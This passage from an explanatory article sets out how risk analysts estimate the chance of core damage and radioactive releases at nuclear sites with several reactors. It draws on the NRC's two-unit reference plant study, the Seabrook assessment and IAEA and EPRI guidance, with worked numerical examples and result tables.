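Schroer and Modarres (2013) looked at a broader set of reports and found that almost 10 percent of the events at US plants over 11 years affected several units, according to the summary by Kim and colleagues. This figure is not comparable with the Oak Ridge count, because Muhlheim and colleagues looked specifically for events that could start an accident. Schroer and Modarres sorted the dependence between units into six classes: initiating events, shared connections, identical components, proximity, people and organisations. The NRC team's list splits shared connections into resources and systems, merges people with organisations, and adds the spread of accidents and the correlated effects of hazards.

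Analysts can learn a lot from these records about how trouble begins at several reactors, but little about how it continues. No American reactor has had core damage since Three Mile Island, so American data cannot show how often radiation from one damaged unit keeps crews away from another, or how often an explosion destroys a neighbouring unit's hoses. Muhlheim and colleagues list such effects among those that risk assessments did not address at the time. To study them, analysts depend largely on a single case, Fukushima.

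Counting events by site also understates how many reactors one event can affect. In August 1996 a power line in Oregon sagged into a tree, and the resulting disturbance shut down two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California and two at Palo Verde in Arizona. The Oak Ridge table lists this as two separate events.

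## How is the accident risk of a whole site calculated?

Analysts usually start with the risk assessment of one reactor and then estimate how often its neighbours would have an accident at the same time. For core damage at two identical reactors, they need three frequencies:

- The single-unit CDF (S) is how often one particular reactor suffers core damage, whatever happens next door. An ordinary PRA produces this figure.
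- The multi-unit CDF (M) is how often both reactors suffer core damage in the same accident.
- The site CDF is how often at least one of the two reactors suffers core damage.

Adding the two single-unit figures together counts every double accident twice, once for each reactor. Subtracting M once corrects this:

site CDF = 2S − M

The average number of cores damaged per year is simpler to calculate, because M cancels out. Accidents that damage exactly one core happen 2(S − M) times a year on average, and accidents that damage both happen M times. The total is 2(S − M) + 2M = 2S damaged cores a year, however strongly the reactors depend on each other. Stronger dependence therefore means fewer accidents but larger ones. The table shows this for two reactors that each have an invented CDF of 1 in 10,000 a year.

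| Share of each reactor's accidents that also damage the other | Accidents at the site per 100,000 years | Average cores damaged per accident | Cores damaged per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 10% | 19 | 1.05 | 20 |
| 50% | 15 | 1.33 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 2.00 | 20 |

For n identical reactors, the site CDF always lies between the single-unit CDF, S, and n × S. The single-unit figure therefore gives the CDF of a two-reactor site to within a factor of two. The hard part of a multi-unit study is estimating M, which indicates how often crews would face two damaged reactors at once. Cooper and colleagues, who did the NRC's study of its two-unit reference plant, argue that adding up the separate assessments gives analysts no new insight.

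The formula also requires S to account for the neighbouring reactor. If Unit 2's assessment leaves out faults that start at Unit 1, or assumes Unit 2 can use a pump that Unit 1 would need, both S and the site CDF are too low.

The NRC team stated its reactor results per year of operation at power, not per calendar year. Converting them means multiplying by 0.93, the share of the time that the reactors run, and then adding the risk from periods of shutdown.

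### The available guidance

Analysts had little guidance for such studies until recently, although the Seabrook assessment looked at two reactors as early as 1983. In 2019 the IAEA published *Technical Approach to Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Multiple Reactor Units* (Safety Reports Series No. 96), which the agency calls the first attempt to extend the usual assessment process to multi-unit issues. The report contains a roadmap for the work and proposes measures of whole-site risk. Its longer companion, *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (No. 110 in the same series, 2023), describes the Level 1 method in detail but offers only principles for Level 2 and a "path forward" for Level 3.

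The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published its own framework for assessing multi-unit risk in 2021. It allows simplified methods for reactors that are "loosely coupled", meaning they have very few dependencies. There is still no finished standard. Cooper and Kuritzky reported in July 2026 that a joint committee of the American Nuclear Society and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers was writing one for existing light-water reactors operating at power.

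### The NRC's method

The NRC team used the IAEA and EPRI documents but devised a shortcut called the cutset estimation method. A cutset is a combination of failures that leads to core damage, but would not if any one of them were absent. One important cutset at the reference plant has only two elements, a loss of grid power and a common-cause failure of the unit's two load sequencers, which connect safety equipment to its emergency generators in the right order. For both reactors to suffer the same accident, both must lose grid power and all four sequencers must fail.

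The method takes each cutset from an existing single-reactor assessment and estimates how likely the other reactor is to fail in the same way.

An initiating event can lead to a double accident only if it disturbs both reactors. The team therefore kept an event only if it would shut down both reactors at once, shut down one and leave the other in a condition that later forces a shutdown, or leave both in such a condition. This excluded, for instance, a ruptured tube in one reactor's steam generator. Eighteen events remained: four kinds of grid power loss, the loss of service water, four fire scenarios, high winds and eight strengths of earthquake.

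The team adjusted the frequency of each event for how often it would affect both reactors. An earthquake always reaches both, so its frequency stays the same, but a loss of grid power may affect only one. The team estimated that 62.5 percent of weather-related losses would affect both reactors, as would 50 percent of those that start in the wider grid and about 6 percent of those that start inside the plant. The 50 percent estimate for the wider grid is well below the 82 percent in the older American record from 1986 to 2004, so even this fairly well-documented input depends on which data the analyst uses.

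**Looking for dependencies.** For each remaining event, the team went through the other kinds of dependence, such as identical components and shared equipment.

An assessment can produce a huge number of cutsets, but most contribute almost nothing to the CDF. For each event, the team ranked the cutsets and kept those that made up about 95 percent of the single-unit CDF. This usually took a few hundred cutsets. The loss of service water needed only 50, and the strongest earthquakes needed one, because a single structural failure at that level is enough to damage the core.

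**Assigning coupling factors.** A coupling factor is the probability that a failure in Unit 1 also occurs in Unit 2. The team used a short list of generic values:

| Type of failure in Unit 1 | Coupling factor |
|---|---|
| Most common-cause failures | 0.2 |
| Common-cause failures in very large groups, such as service water pumps | 1.0 |
| Failure to recover grid power | 1.0 |
| A few operator actions that the team judged partly dependent | 0.1 |
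| Other operator actions and random equipment failures | None (independent) |
| Earthquake damage, where correlated failures alone cause core damage | 1.0 |
| Earthquake damage combined with an uncorrelated failure | Mostly 0.1, or 0.01 in some very strong earthquakes |

**Adding up.** The last step is to calculate how often each cutset leads to damage at both reactors, and then to sum the results.

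### The equation and a worked example

For cutset number i, Cooper and Kuritzky give an equation that, in simpler symbols, reads:

Mᵢ = Sᵢ × (F₂ / F₁) × (c + q − c × q)

- Mᵢ is the yearly frequency of accidents in which cutset i damages Unit 1 and Unit 2 suffers core damage too.
- Sᵢ is the yearly frequency with which cutset i damages Unit 1, from the single-unit assessment.
- F₁ is the frequency of the initiating event at Unit 1, and F₂ is the frequency with which that event hits both units. Their ratio is the share of such events that the two reactors have in common.
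- c is the coupling factor for the cutset.
- q is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that a reactor suffers core damage by any route once the initiating event has happened. It equals the single-unit CDF from that event divided by F₁.

The expression in brackets is the chance that Unit 2 also suffers core damage. The failure in Unit 1 can repeat in Unit 2 (probability c), or Unit 2 can fail separately after the same initiating event (probability q). Subtracting c × q avoids double-counting the cases where both happen.

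Here is an invented example. A cutset damages Unit 1 once in a million years on average. Its initiating event always hits both reactors, so F₂ / F₁ is 1. The coupling factor is 0.2 and the conditional core damage probability is 0.001. The bracket is then

0.2 + 0.001 − 0.0002 = 0.2008

and Mᵢ is 1 in a million multiplied by 0.2008, or about 2 in 10 million a year. If the reactors were independent apart from sharing the initiating event, c would be 0 and the bracket would be just 0.001. Mᵢ would then be 1 in a billion a year. The coupling factor makes the double accident about 200 times as frequent.

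Almost all of the result comes from the coupling factor c. Halving c to 0.1 nearly halves the result, whereas doubling q to 0.002 adds less than half a percent. This is typical of well-protected plants, where a core rarely fails even after a serious disturbance. But after a loss of service water at the reference plant, q is 0.25, so the second reactor would be in serious danger even without any coupling.

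Once the team has a value for each cutset, it adds the values and scales the sum up to account for the cutsets it left out. If the chosen cutsets cover 95 percent of the single-unit CDF, the team divides the sum by 0.95. This assumes that the omitted cutsets contain about the same mix of dependent and independent failures as the chosen ones.

### When one factor per cutset is too crude

A cutset may contain several failures, and Unit 2 has the same accident only if all of them happen there too. The basic method often applies a factor to only one of them. One cutset for weather-related loss of grid power combines a common-cause failure of the emergency generators with the operators' failure to reconnect equipment after the grid comes back. The team judged that the two crews would make this mistake independently, with a probability of about 0.057 each. The generator factor alone gives a probability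 of 0.2 that Unit 2 has the same accident, but including the second crew's mistake gives 0.2 × 0.057, or about 0.011. The basic method therefore overstates this cutset's contribution by a factor of about 17.

When Cooper and colleagues corrected such cases in the cutsets for weather-related losses, the multi-unit CDF fell surprisingly little, from 4.47 to 4.35 in 10 million a year, or less than 3 percent. The largest contributions came from cutsets in which shared failures were the main factor.

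The correction was essential for the loss of service water because all 50 cutsets involved failures in large groups of components with a coupling factor of 1.0. Taken alone, that factor would mean that every such accident at Unit 1 also happened at Unit 2. The team therefore included the other failures in the cutsets. The factor for the whole cutset became 0.2 where core damage also required the seals on a reactor's main coolant pumps to fail, which has a probability of 0.2. It became 0.1 where core damage also required a partly dependent operator error, and 0.02 where it required both.

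Even when refined, the shortcut represents the second reactor only as a probability, without listing that reactor's own failures. Analysts therefore can't use the standard calculations that rank components by how much they contribute to double accidents. An operator who wants to know which pump to improve would need a fuller model.

### A joint model of both reactors

In the more traditional approach, the analyst builds one model of the whole site. Each accident sequence at Unit 1 leads into the full set of branches for Unit 2, and every path ends in one of four states: no core damage, damage at Unit 1 only, damage at Unit 2 only, or damage at both. The software works through all the combinations, but analysts still have to write rules that replace a pair of separate failures with a shared one wherever the two reactors depend on each other.

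A variant starts from each reactor's list of cutsets. The analyst turns each list into one large "or" statement (the core is damaged if this cutset happens, or that one, and so on), then uses the software to find the cases where both reactors' statements are true.

Either approach handles combinations of several failures better than the NRC's spreadsheets do. The team wanted to build a joint model, but the agency's software, SAPHIRE, could not handle one that large. Programmers later modified SAPHIRE to run the cutset variant, too late for the core damage calculations but in time for the work on releases. A joint model would have combined the coupling factors more exactly, but it wouldn't have removed the main uncertainty, because it needs the same factors.

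### Six reactors

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of reactors. If an initiating event has 300 important cutsets at one reactor, two reactors have 90,000 possible pairs, and six have about 700 trillion possible sets of six. An accident at a six-reactor site could also damage any of 63 groups of reactors, from a single reactor to all six. Cooper and colleagues warn that both their shortcut and the traditional model may become impractical beyond two reactors.

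Monte Carlo sampling avoids listing every combination of failures. Each trial starts with the initiating event, and the computer draws a random outcome for every component on the site. It draws a failure that all the reactors share only once and applies it to all of them. Then it records which cores would be damaged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole site loses grid power once in 100 years on average, and that in a million trials at least one core is damaged in 2,000 and all six are damaged in 50. The site CDF from this event is then 0.01 × 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000 a year. The frequency of damage to all six is 5 in 10 million a year.

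Sampling also works well for strong earthquakes, where many failures are likely at once and adding up cutsets can overstate the total. It is less accurate for rare outcomes. The estimate based on 2,000 trials has a random error of about 2 percent, the one based on 50 has an error of about 14 percent, and an outcome that happens once in ten million trials would probably not appear at all. Running more trials reduces the random error but not errors in the coupling factors, which the analyst must still supply.

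### Scaling up from one reactor

Sometimes an analyst only needs to know whether a site's risk could be unacceptably high. Stutzke (2014), in *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Accident Risk*, derived an upper limit for this purpose from an assessment of a single reactor. He worked at the NRC, and his formula covers harm to people as well as core damage. For a site with n identical reactors:

site risk ≤ n × R(common) + n² × R(single)

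R(common) is one reactor's risk from events that strike the whole site, such as earthquakes. R(single) is the reactor's risk from events that start at one reactor, such as a broken pipe. The formula assumes that the harm from an accident is proportional to the number of reactors that release radioactive material.

The first term follows from counting damaged cores. If harm is proportional to the number of reactors damaged, the average harm from n reactors is n times that from one, whether an earthquake damages them together or separately.

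The n² in the other term covers the possibility that an accident at one reactor spreads. Suppose a site has two reactors and a disturbance starts at Unit 1. Let a be the probability that it damages only Unit 1, b the probability that it damages both, and d the probability that it damages only Unit 2. The average number of damaged cores is a + 2b + d. Stutzke argues that d can't be larger than a, because the events at Unit 1 would first have to cause a disturbance at Unit 2. The average is therefore at most 2a + 2b, which is twice the a + b that the single-reactor assessment gives for damage to Unit 1. A disturbance could equally start at Unit 2, which doubles the limit to four, or n², times the single-reactor figure.

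Stutzke applied the formula to the two-reactor Surry plant in Virginia, using figures from the NRC's 1990 study. For a person within ten miles, earthquake-caused accidents at one reactor added 3.1 in 100 million a year to the risk of cancer, and accidents caused by internal events and fires added 0.18 in 100 million. The upper limit for the site is therefore 2 × 3.1 plus 4 × 0.18, or 6.9 in 100 million a year. If no accident that began at one reactor ever spread to the other, the same assumptions would give about 6.6 in 100 million. The two results are close because earthquakes account for most of the risk. At a plant where pipe breaks and fires made up most of the risk, the upper limit could be almost twice the true value for two reactors, and the gap could be larger for more reactors.

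The formula also requires identical reactors. Stutzke gives the example of a site where each of two reactors has two emergency generators and a fifth can serve either. If the assessment of one reactor includes the fifth generator, doubling it in effect gives the site six. Leaving the fifth out overstates the site's risk. He also considers the method inadequate when the calculation includes fuel pools, which fail in different ways from reactors, or when neighbouring plants have different designs.

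The NRC applied the approach to American multi-unit sites in an appendix, *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Nuclear Power Plant Site Risks*, and had to improvise many of the inputs. Many plants had no agency estimate for fires, so the staff multiplied the core damage frequency from internal events by 5.7. This deliberately high value was the 80th percentile of a distribution fitted to plants where the ratio ranged from about a quarter to 17. For tornadoes, they assumed that any wind above 130 miles an hour would damage the core. They had no estimates for external floods or hurricanes and left them out, so the resulting "upper limit" can't cover an accident like the one at Fukushima Daiichi, even if the formula is sound.

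### From damaged cores to doses

Each reactor's core is either damaged or not, but a release can take many forms. The containment may be open from the start, fail after a day when hydrogen burns, or hold for several days. Level 2 assessments sort these possibilities into release categories. With ten categories, two identical reactors can produce 55 different pairs and six can produce 5,005 combinations, and the computing effort grows accordingly. The NRC team calculated M for all eighteen initiating events but followed only two through to releases and doses: a weather-related loss of grid power and one very strong earthquake.

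The team treated most of the operator actions that prevent core damage as independent between the two units, but the actions that limit a release after core damage are linked, because both units would need the same portable equipment and staff.

To see how the pools affect site risk, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) worked through one earthquake scenario in detail in *Integrated Site Risk for Two-Unit Site*. They chose ground motion of 1.1 to 1.5 times the acceleration of gravity because crews would then have to protect both the reactors and the pools in the first 24 hours. In stronger earthquakes, so much water would slosh out of the pools that the fuel would be uncovered immediately and crews couldn't get near it. In weaker ones, the pools would need no help for many days.

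The team assumed that both reactors would suffer core damage at the same time if their containments failed in the same way. Radioactive gas would start to leave the containment between 21 and 55 hours after the earthquake, depending on the type of failure. The pools would start to release material after 60 or 153 hours, depending on how recently one of the reactors had refuelled. The team assumed that evacuation of the emergency planning zone would be complete after 12.5 hours, well before any release. The doses depend heavily on this assumption, and the earthquake in the scenario is strong enough to cause extensive structural damage across the site. The team also ran a version of the calculation with a degraded evacuation.

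The team calculated the harm to people by adding the estimates for the reactors to those for the pools. In one combination, an average person within ten miles has a chance of fatal cancer of about 0.95 in 1,000 from the reactors' releases and 1.2 in 1,000 from the pools' releases, for a total of 2.15 in 1,000. The NRC's computer program for calculating doses can model several sources together, but the team had no such runs that included the pools.

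Adding the reactors' risks together probably overstates the cancer risk somewhat. The NRC staff doubled the releases from an earlier accident study and found that the harm to health less than doubled. One likely reason is that authorities move more people away after a larger release. The result may not apply to prompt deaths, which occur only above a threshold dose and were practically absent from the earlier study.

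The final goal is to calculate what the NRC calls integrated site risk, the combined risk of a release from every radioactive source on the site, over all hazards and operating states. The project has a volume with that title, but Cooper and colleagues state that they did not calculate it. They estimated the risk of accidents in which two reactors, or two reactors and the pools, fail together. The full figure would also have to include accidents that involve one reactor and a pool, and earthquakes during shutdown, for which the project had no model.

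### Where the data are thin

The coupling factors are the weakest inputs, although they hardly affect the site CDF. If M is a tenth of S, the site CDF is 1.9 × S. If the true M is twice as large, the site CDF is 1.8 × S, about 5 percent lower. However, the frequency of double accidents, which a multi-unit study is meant to measure, doubles.

Plants record few common-cause failures, in which several similar components fail from one cause, and far fewer in large groups. Each reactor at the reference plant has six service water pumps and eight cooling tower fans, so a group that spans both units contains twelve pumps or sixteen fans. No operating record is long enough to show how often all of them would fail together. For ordinary components, the team chose 0.2 as a cautious figure after looking at the values SAPHIRE calculates for groups of two and four. For the very large groups, it assumed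 total dependence, which it considers very conservative.

The calculation for service water uses this assumption twice. The loss of service water itself mostly results from a common-cause failure of the pumps, which the team assumed would always affect both reactors. A lower factor would reduce the multi-unit CDF from this event in proportion.

Analysts don't know how strongly earthquake damage in different units is correlated, so the IAEA suggests treating components as either fully correlated or fully independent. In the version of this rule quoted by Cooper and colleagues, components are fully correlated only if they are essentially identical, in the same building, on the same level and facing the same way. Equipment in different units often doesn't meet these conditions. The NRC team still assumed full correlation for many pairs, because preliminary calculations suggested that this didn't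 overstate the risk enough to justify more work.

Its choice for mixed cutsets, which combine correlated earthquake damage with something else, is harder to defend. The analyst first used a factor of 0.1 for all of them, then lowered it to 0.01 for the very strong earthquakes because a high value there would have had more effect on the result. A stronger earthquake should make joint failure more likely, or at least no less likely. The reduction may well have corrected an overestimate, but the analyst justified it by its effect on the result, not by how the equipment behaves. For high winds, the specialist in charge judged that no correlation was needed.

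**Human action.** The analysts based the factor of 0.1 for partly dependent operator errors on their knowledge of the plant and their judgement. They estimate that a lower value could reduce the multi-unit CDF from a loss of service water by up to 20 percent. There is less basis for the opposite case, in which an emergency at one reactor makes mistakes at the other more likely. The two crews at the reference plant work in separate control rooms, which supports treating most of their actions as independent while each deals with its own reactor. The support is weaker for the later stages of an accident, when both crews would need the same pumps.

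## What have risk assessments of multi-unit sites found?

Two American studies, four decades apart, estimated how often one accident would damage both reactors at a two-reactor site. Both found that between 10 and 15 percent of a reactor's core damage accidents would also damage its neighbour, and that earthquakes would cause most of these double accidents. They seem to differ on how much worse a double accident would be for people nearby.

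### Seabrook, 1983

The consulting firm Pickard, Lowe and Garrick assessed the Seabrook station when its owners still planned to build two reactors. The analysts estimated three frequencies:

- One particular reactor would suffer core damage 2.3 times in 10,000 reactor-years.
- Both reactors would suffer it in the same accident 3.2 times in 100,000 site-years.
- At least one reactor would suffer it 4.3 times in 10,000 site-years.

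These figures fit the formula for a two-reactor site, since 2 × 2.3 − 0.32 is about 4.3. On average, the site would have a core damage accident every 2,300 years and an accident damaging both cores every 31,000 years. About 14 percent of each reactor's accidents would also damage the other reactor. If the reactors failed independently, both would suffer core damage in the same year about 5 times in 100 million years. The estimated frequency of double accidents is about 600 times that.

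Earthquakes were the main cause of the double accidents. The estimates are more than 40 years old, and the owners never built the second reactor, so nobody could check the assumptions about it against a real plant.

### The NRC's two-reactor plant

The NRC's study of its reference plant is much more recent, but it describes the plant as it was in 2012. Cooper and colleagues published the results in a draft volume in August 2025. They call the work a proof of concept, and the NRC says it will not be the sole basis for any regulatory decision about the plant.

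The team estimated a multi-unit CDF of 1.3 in 100,000 per year of operation at power, compared with a single-unit CDF of 1.25 in 10,000. The table groups their results by cause and gives frequencies per million years at power.

| Cause | Core damage at one particular reactor | Core damage at both | Share of one reactor's accidents that also damage the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 10.8 | 6.9 | 63% |
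| Loss of service water | 8.8 | 3.2 | 37% |
| High winds | 13.8 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Loss of grid power | 39.6 | 1.8 | 5% |
| Fires | 52.4 | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| Total | 125.4 | 13.0 | 10% |

Single and double accidents have very different main causes. Fires account for about 42 percent of the single-unit CDF but only 2 percent of the multi-unit CDF, because most fires stay in one unit. Earthquakes account for 9 percent of the single-unit CDF and 53 percent of the multi-unit CDF. Loss of service water accounts for 25 percent of the multi-unit CDF, and loss of grid power for 14 percent. An operator who used only the single-reactor assessment to choose improvements would probably start with fires, and would do little about double accidents.

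The overall share of 10 percent is probably a little too high, because the single-unit total covers only the kinds of event that can affect both reactors and so excludes accidents such as a ruptured steam generator tube. The draft volume gives a frequency of 1.6 in 10,000 a year for releases from one reactor at power, over all hazards, and double accidents are about 8 percent of that.

The draft also contains some minor errors. For high winds, it states that double accidents are less than 1 percent of the single-unit CDF, but its own frequencies give the 6 percent in the table. The total doesn't depend on this percentage.

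### Why the middle-sized earthquakes matter most

The team divided earthquakes into eight strengths, measured by ground acceleration relative to gravity. The chances in the third and fourth columns follow from the frequencies in the draft.

| Ground acceleration (multiples of gravity) | Average interval between such earthquakes | Chance of damaging one particular core | Share of those accidents that also damage the other | Double accidents per million years |
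|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 | 610 years | 0.08% | 6% | 0.08 |
| 0.3–0.5 | 4,600 years | 0.6% | 10% | 0.12 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 21,000 years | 3% | 51% | 0.82 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 75,000 years | 18% | 76% | 1.85 |
| 0.9–1.1 | 235,000 years | 53% | 90% | 2.02 |
| 1.1–1.5 | 520,000 years | 91% | 98% | 1.72 |
| 1.5–2.5 | 4 million years | 94% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Above 2.5 | 430 million years | 100% | 100% | 0.002 |

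Weak earthquakes are fairly common but rarely damage a core. The strongest almost always damage both cores but are too rare to add much to the total. The three strengths from 0.7 to 1.5 together produce 43 percent of double accidents from all causes.

In the strongest earthquakes, the 100 percent overlap between the two reactors' accidents doesn't depend much on how the analysts linked damage at one reactor to damage at the other. An earthquake of 1.1 to 1.5 times gravity damages any given core 91 percent of the time. Even if the reactors failed independently in such an earthquake, 91 percent of one reactor's accidents would involve the other, compared with the 98 percent that the team calculated. The assumption about correlated damage matters much more at 0.5 to 0.7 times gravity, where independence would give about 3 percent instead of 51.

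Cooper and colleagues calculated this kind of lower limit for several other causes by assuming that the two reactors fail independently after an event strikes both. For loss of grid power, the limit is 0.03 double accidents per million years, while their estimate is 1.8, so nearly all of the estimate comes from the generic coupling factors, mostly the 0.2 for common-cause failures. For loss of service water, the limit of 2.2 is much closer to the estimate of 3.2, because that event is so likely to damage a core in any case.

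The same calculation for earthquakes gives about 3.5 per million years, roughly half the team's figure. Adding the limits for high winds and leaving the fire estimates unchanged gives a total of about 6 per million. So weaker coupling between the reactors could roughly halve the study's result, but could not reduce it to almost nothing. (The total still relies on the assumption that a loss of service water always strikes both reactors.)

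The result could be too low by a larger margin. If every event that struck both reactors and damaged one core also damaged the other, loss of grid power alone would cause about 18 double accidents per million years, more than the team's total for all causes. The team does not expect this because it considers its coupling factors cautious.

### What newer equipment changes

Since 2012, the plant has adopted FLEX, the American industry's post-Fukushima strategy of using portable pumps, generators and other backup equipment to keep fuel cool during a long loss of power. Its main coolant pumps also have new seals that leak less when they lose cooling. Cooper and colleagues repeated the multi-unit calculation with these changes, except for fires.

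The multi-unit CDF fell by half, from 13.0 to 6.5 per million years, but the reduction varied widely with what started the accident. Double accidents from a loss of service water fell by 94 percent, mainly because of the new seals. Those from a loss of grid power fell by 85 to 90 percent, depending on why the power was lost, and those from high winds fell by about 70 percent. Those from earthquakes fell by 24 to 30 percent when the ground acceleration was below 0.9 times gravity, and by 3 percent or less when it was above 1.1 times gravity. Portable pumps can't help much when the earthquake has wrecked the structures that hold the cooling systems.

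As a result, earthquakes cause about 88 percent of the remaining double accidents. More equipment of the same kind would bring smaller gains, because most of the remaining risk comes from damage it cannot prevent.

### What the containments do

The containments behaved very differently in the two double accidents that the team followed as far as releases.

In the first case, bad weather cuts the grid connection and both cores are damaged. The containments then behave almost independently, because whether hydrogen burns in one has little to do with whether it burns in the other. The most likely outcome, at 38 percent, is that one containment fails late and the other holds. At least one containment holds about 63 percent of the time.

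In the second case, an earthquake with ground acceleration of 1.1 to 1.5 times gravity, the analysts assumed that if the shaking prevented one containment from closing off its pipes and vents, it would do the same to the other. Both containments are then open from the start in 11 percent of outcomes, and there are almost no outcomes with one open and one closed. If the reactors were independent, about 30 percent of outcomes would have one open and one closed.

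In this second calculation, the frequencies of the possible outcomes add up to 2.47 per million years, which is impossible because the earthquake that causes them happens only 1.92 times per million years. The software overstates the total when failures are very likely, partly because it treats a component's survival as nearly certain and counts overlapping combinations of failures more than once. The team wrote its own program, which greatly reduced the error but could not remove it. The risk figures for this earthquake are therefore too high by at least 29 percent.

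The team also checked whether two releases, each too small or too slow to count as "large" or "large and early", could qualify together. They concluded that this would take an implausible coincidence at the reference plant, so double accidents do not raise the site's frequency of large early releases. The biggest release below the threshold for "large" is about a fifth of that threshold, so two of them cannot reach it. Six similar reactors might reach it if they all released material in the same accident.

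### Do the consequences add up?

The Seabrook analysts found that a double release made it about five times as likely that at least one person would die promptly of radiation. The NRC staff found that doubled releases less than doubled the harm to health. These results don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of harm, and the reference plant study reproduced both effects.

Prompt death occurs only above a high dose, so doubling the dose can multiply the chance of a prompt death many times over, or raise it from zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 1 unit and that one release gives the worst-placed neighbour a dose of 0.6. One release causes no prompt deaths, but two at the same time give that neighbour 1.2 units, which may be fatal. The Seabrook measure is especially sensitive to this because one person above the threshold can be enough to produce "at least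 one early death".

These calculations use no such threshold for cancer. People who have already evacuated because of the first release get little or no extra dose from the second, so the average cancer risk rises more slowly than the amount released.

Cooper and colleagues tested 25 pairs of releases with the NRC's program for calculating doses. They compared the harm from each pair with the total harm the two releases would cause separately. A value of 1.0 in the table means the harm from the pair equals that total. The figures assume the evacuation goes as planned.

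| Releases from the two reactors | Prompt death | Cancer death within 10 miles | Economic cost within 50 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment open from the start at both | None in either case | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Hydrogen burn breaks containment at both | None in either case | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Late containment failure at both | None in either case | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Steam generator tubes fail during the accident at both | 36 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
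| A tube rupture starts the accident at both | 16 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| One tube rupture of each kind | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The cancer risk from combined releases never exceeded the sum of the risks from the separate releases. With two hydrogen burns, an average person within ten miles had a 0.80 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer, about a fifth more than the 0.67 in 1,000 chance with one. Costs were closer to the sum of the separate costs, ranging from about half of that sum to 30 percent above it.

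Prompt deaths followed the pattern suggested by the Seabrook result only when two identical releases happened together. Two simultaneous tube failures during an accident carried 36 times the prompt-death risk of two separate ones combined. For another pair, in which both containments failed early, that risk rose from zero to a very small value. In 18 of the 25 pairs, there were no prompt deaths.

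A second accident can even reduce the risk to nearby residents if it leads to an earlier evacuation. An accident that starts with a tube rupture develops slowly, and the team assumed that officials would declare a general emergency only after 47 hours. On its own, this accident gives an average nearby resident a 2.5 in 10 million chance of prompt death. If the other reactor has a hydrogen burn accident at the same time, officials declare the emergency after 3 hours, people leave earlier, and the calculated risk of prompt death falls to zero.

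A double accident has worse consequences than two separate accidents combined only if the releases are both large and close together in time. These conditions rarely occur together at the reference plant. An accident that starts with a tube rupture usually begins at one reactor alone, so two at once are implausible. Earthquakes do cause simultaneous releases, but the main types of release in the calculation were too small to cause prompt deaths.

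These calculations make the favourable assumptions that an accident at one reactor does not affect how the accident at the other develops, and that emergency plans work as well for two accidents as for one. At Fukushima Daiichi, explosions and radiation at some units hampered the work at others. When the team tested a worse evacuation, the risk of prompt death from two tube failures during the accident rose more than fourfold, to about 1.8 in 100,000, while the cancer risk hardly changed for most pairs.

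### Fuel pools and dry storage

The reference site also has two connected fuel pools and a dry storage facility. The team left the dry storage out of the combined calculation because it is independent of the rest of the site.

In the study, the pools' release frequency over all hazards and operating states is 5.8 in 10 million a year, less than half a percent of the figure for one reactor at power. The pools add about 1 percent as much to a neighbour's cancer risk as that reactor does. But a pool release is very expensive. In the earthquake scenario, if a reactor has recently refuelled, the pools cause about 43 billion dollars of damage within 50 miles (in 2015 dollars), compared with 8 billion for two reactors with open containments. The health objectives don't include this cost.

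The team estimated that, in this one scenario, both reactors and the pools would release material together 3.1 times in 100 million years. The earthquake breaks the pool liner about 10.5 percent of the time, and the plant is in one of the two relevant phases of its operating cycle about 36 percent of the time. Multiplying these gives a pool release in 3.8 percent of the double accidents. The estimate is cautious because it gives no credit for crews refilling the pools. But it covers only two of the ten combinations of reactor releases, and those two make up a third of the total. Applying the 3.8 percent to all ten would give about 9 times in 100 million years.

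In 2014, EPRI modelled one pressurised-water reactor and its pool, and reached a different view of the pool's risk. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, the pool's frequency of large early releases was more than ten times the reactor's, and earthquake damage to the pool made up about 96 percent of the combined frequency. About 16 percent of the pool accidents caused by earthquakes came from a simultaneous severe accident at the reactor. EPRI used an older earthquake model, which may explain some of the difference from the NRC's results. The choice of measure also matters, because most reactor accidents don't produce a large early release, so a rare pool accident can dominate that measure while adding little to the total cancer risk.

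### How the results compare with the health objectives

The cancer objective allows a nuclear plant to add 2 in a million a year to an average neighbour's risk of fatal cancer. According to the draft volume, one reactor at power adds about 6.4 in 100 million over all hazards, or 3 percent of the limit, even though its CDF in 2012 was 1.25 in 10,000, above the American guideline. The guideline allows for a 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer per accident, but the average release at this plant gives a neighbour about a 1 in 2,500 chance.

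The simplest way to estimate the risk of the whole site is to add the risks from the reactors and the pools. Two reactors at power contribute about 12 in 100 million, adjusted for the 93 percent of the time they run. Shutdown periods add about 3 in 100 million, using the higher figure that Cooper, Wagner and colleagues gave in July 2026, and the pools add less than 0.1 in 100 million. The total is about 15 in 100 million, or 7 percent of the objective. Adding the reactors together slightly overstates the risk.

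The team calculated doses for two kinds of double accident. These give a neighbour 1.5 to 1.9 times the cancer risk of the average release from one reactor. If that holds for double accidents from every cause, they account for roughly 8 percent of the site's cancer risk from operation at power.

Double accidents at this site add very little risk compared with the prompt death objective of 5 in 10 million a year, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. If every double accident were the worst of the 25 pairs and the evacuation went badly, an average person nearby would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of prompt death in each one. Multiplying by the multi-unit CDF gives about 4 in 10 billion a year, less than a thousandth of the objective. (The draft's text gives this risk for people within one mile of the site, though the heading of its table says ten miles.) Even a much higher multi-unit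 CDF would leave a wide margin.

These results apply to one site with two reactors and few shared systems. The calculations omit earthquakes, fires and high winds during shutdown, and double accidents that start while either reactor is shut down. The shutdown estimates are also unsettled, because the release frequency from internal events rose from 1.2 in 100,000 a year in the 2025 draft to 4.7 in 100,000 in the 2026 paper.

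If the risks simply added up, it would take about 27 reactors like these on one site to reach the cancer objective, but adding the risks is not a safe way to judge large sites. Cooper and colleagues warn that their conclusion that double accidents play a small role may not hold for plants with many units or more shared safety equipment. At such plants, small releases could combine into a large one, and tighter links between the reactors could bring the releases closer together in time.

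## Should a safety goal cover the whole site, and where does it?

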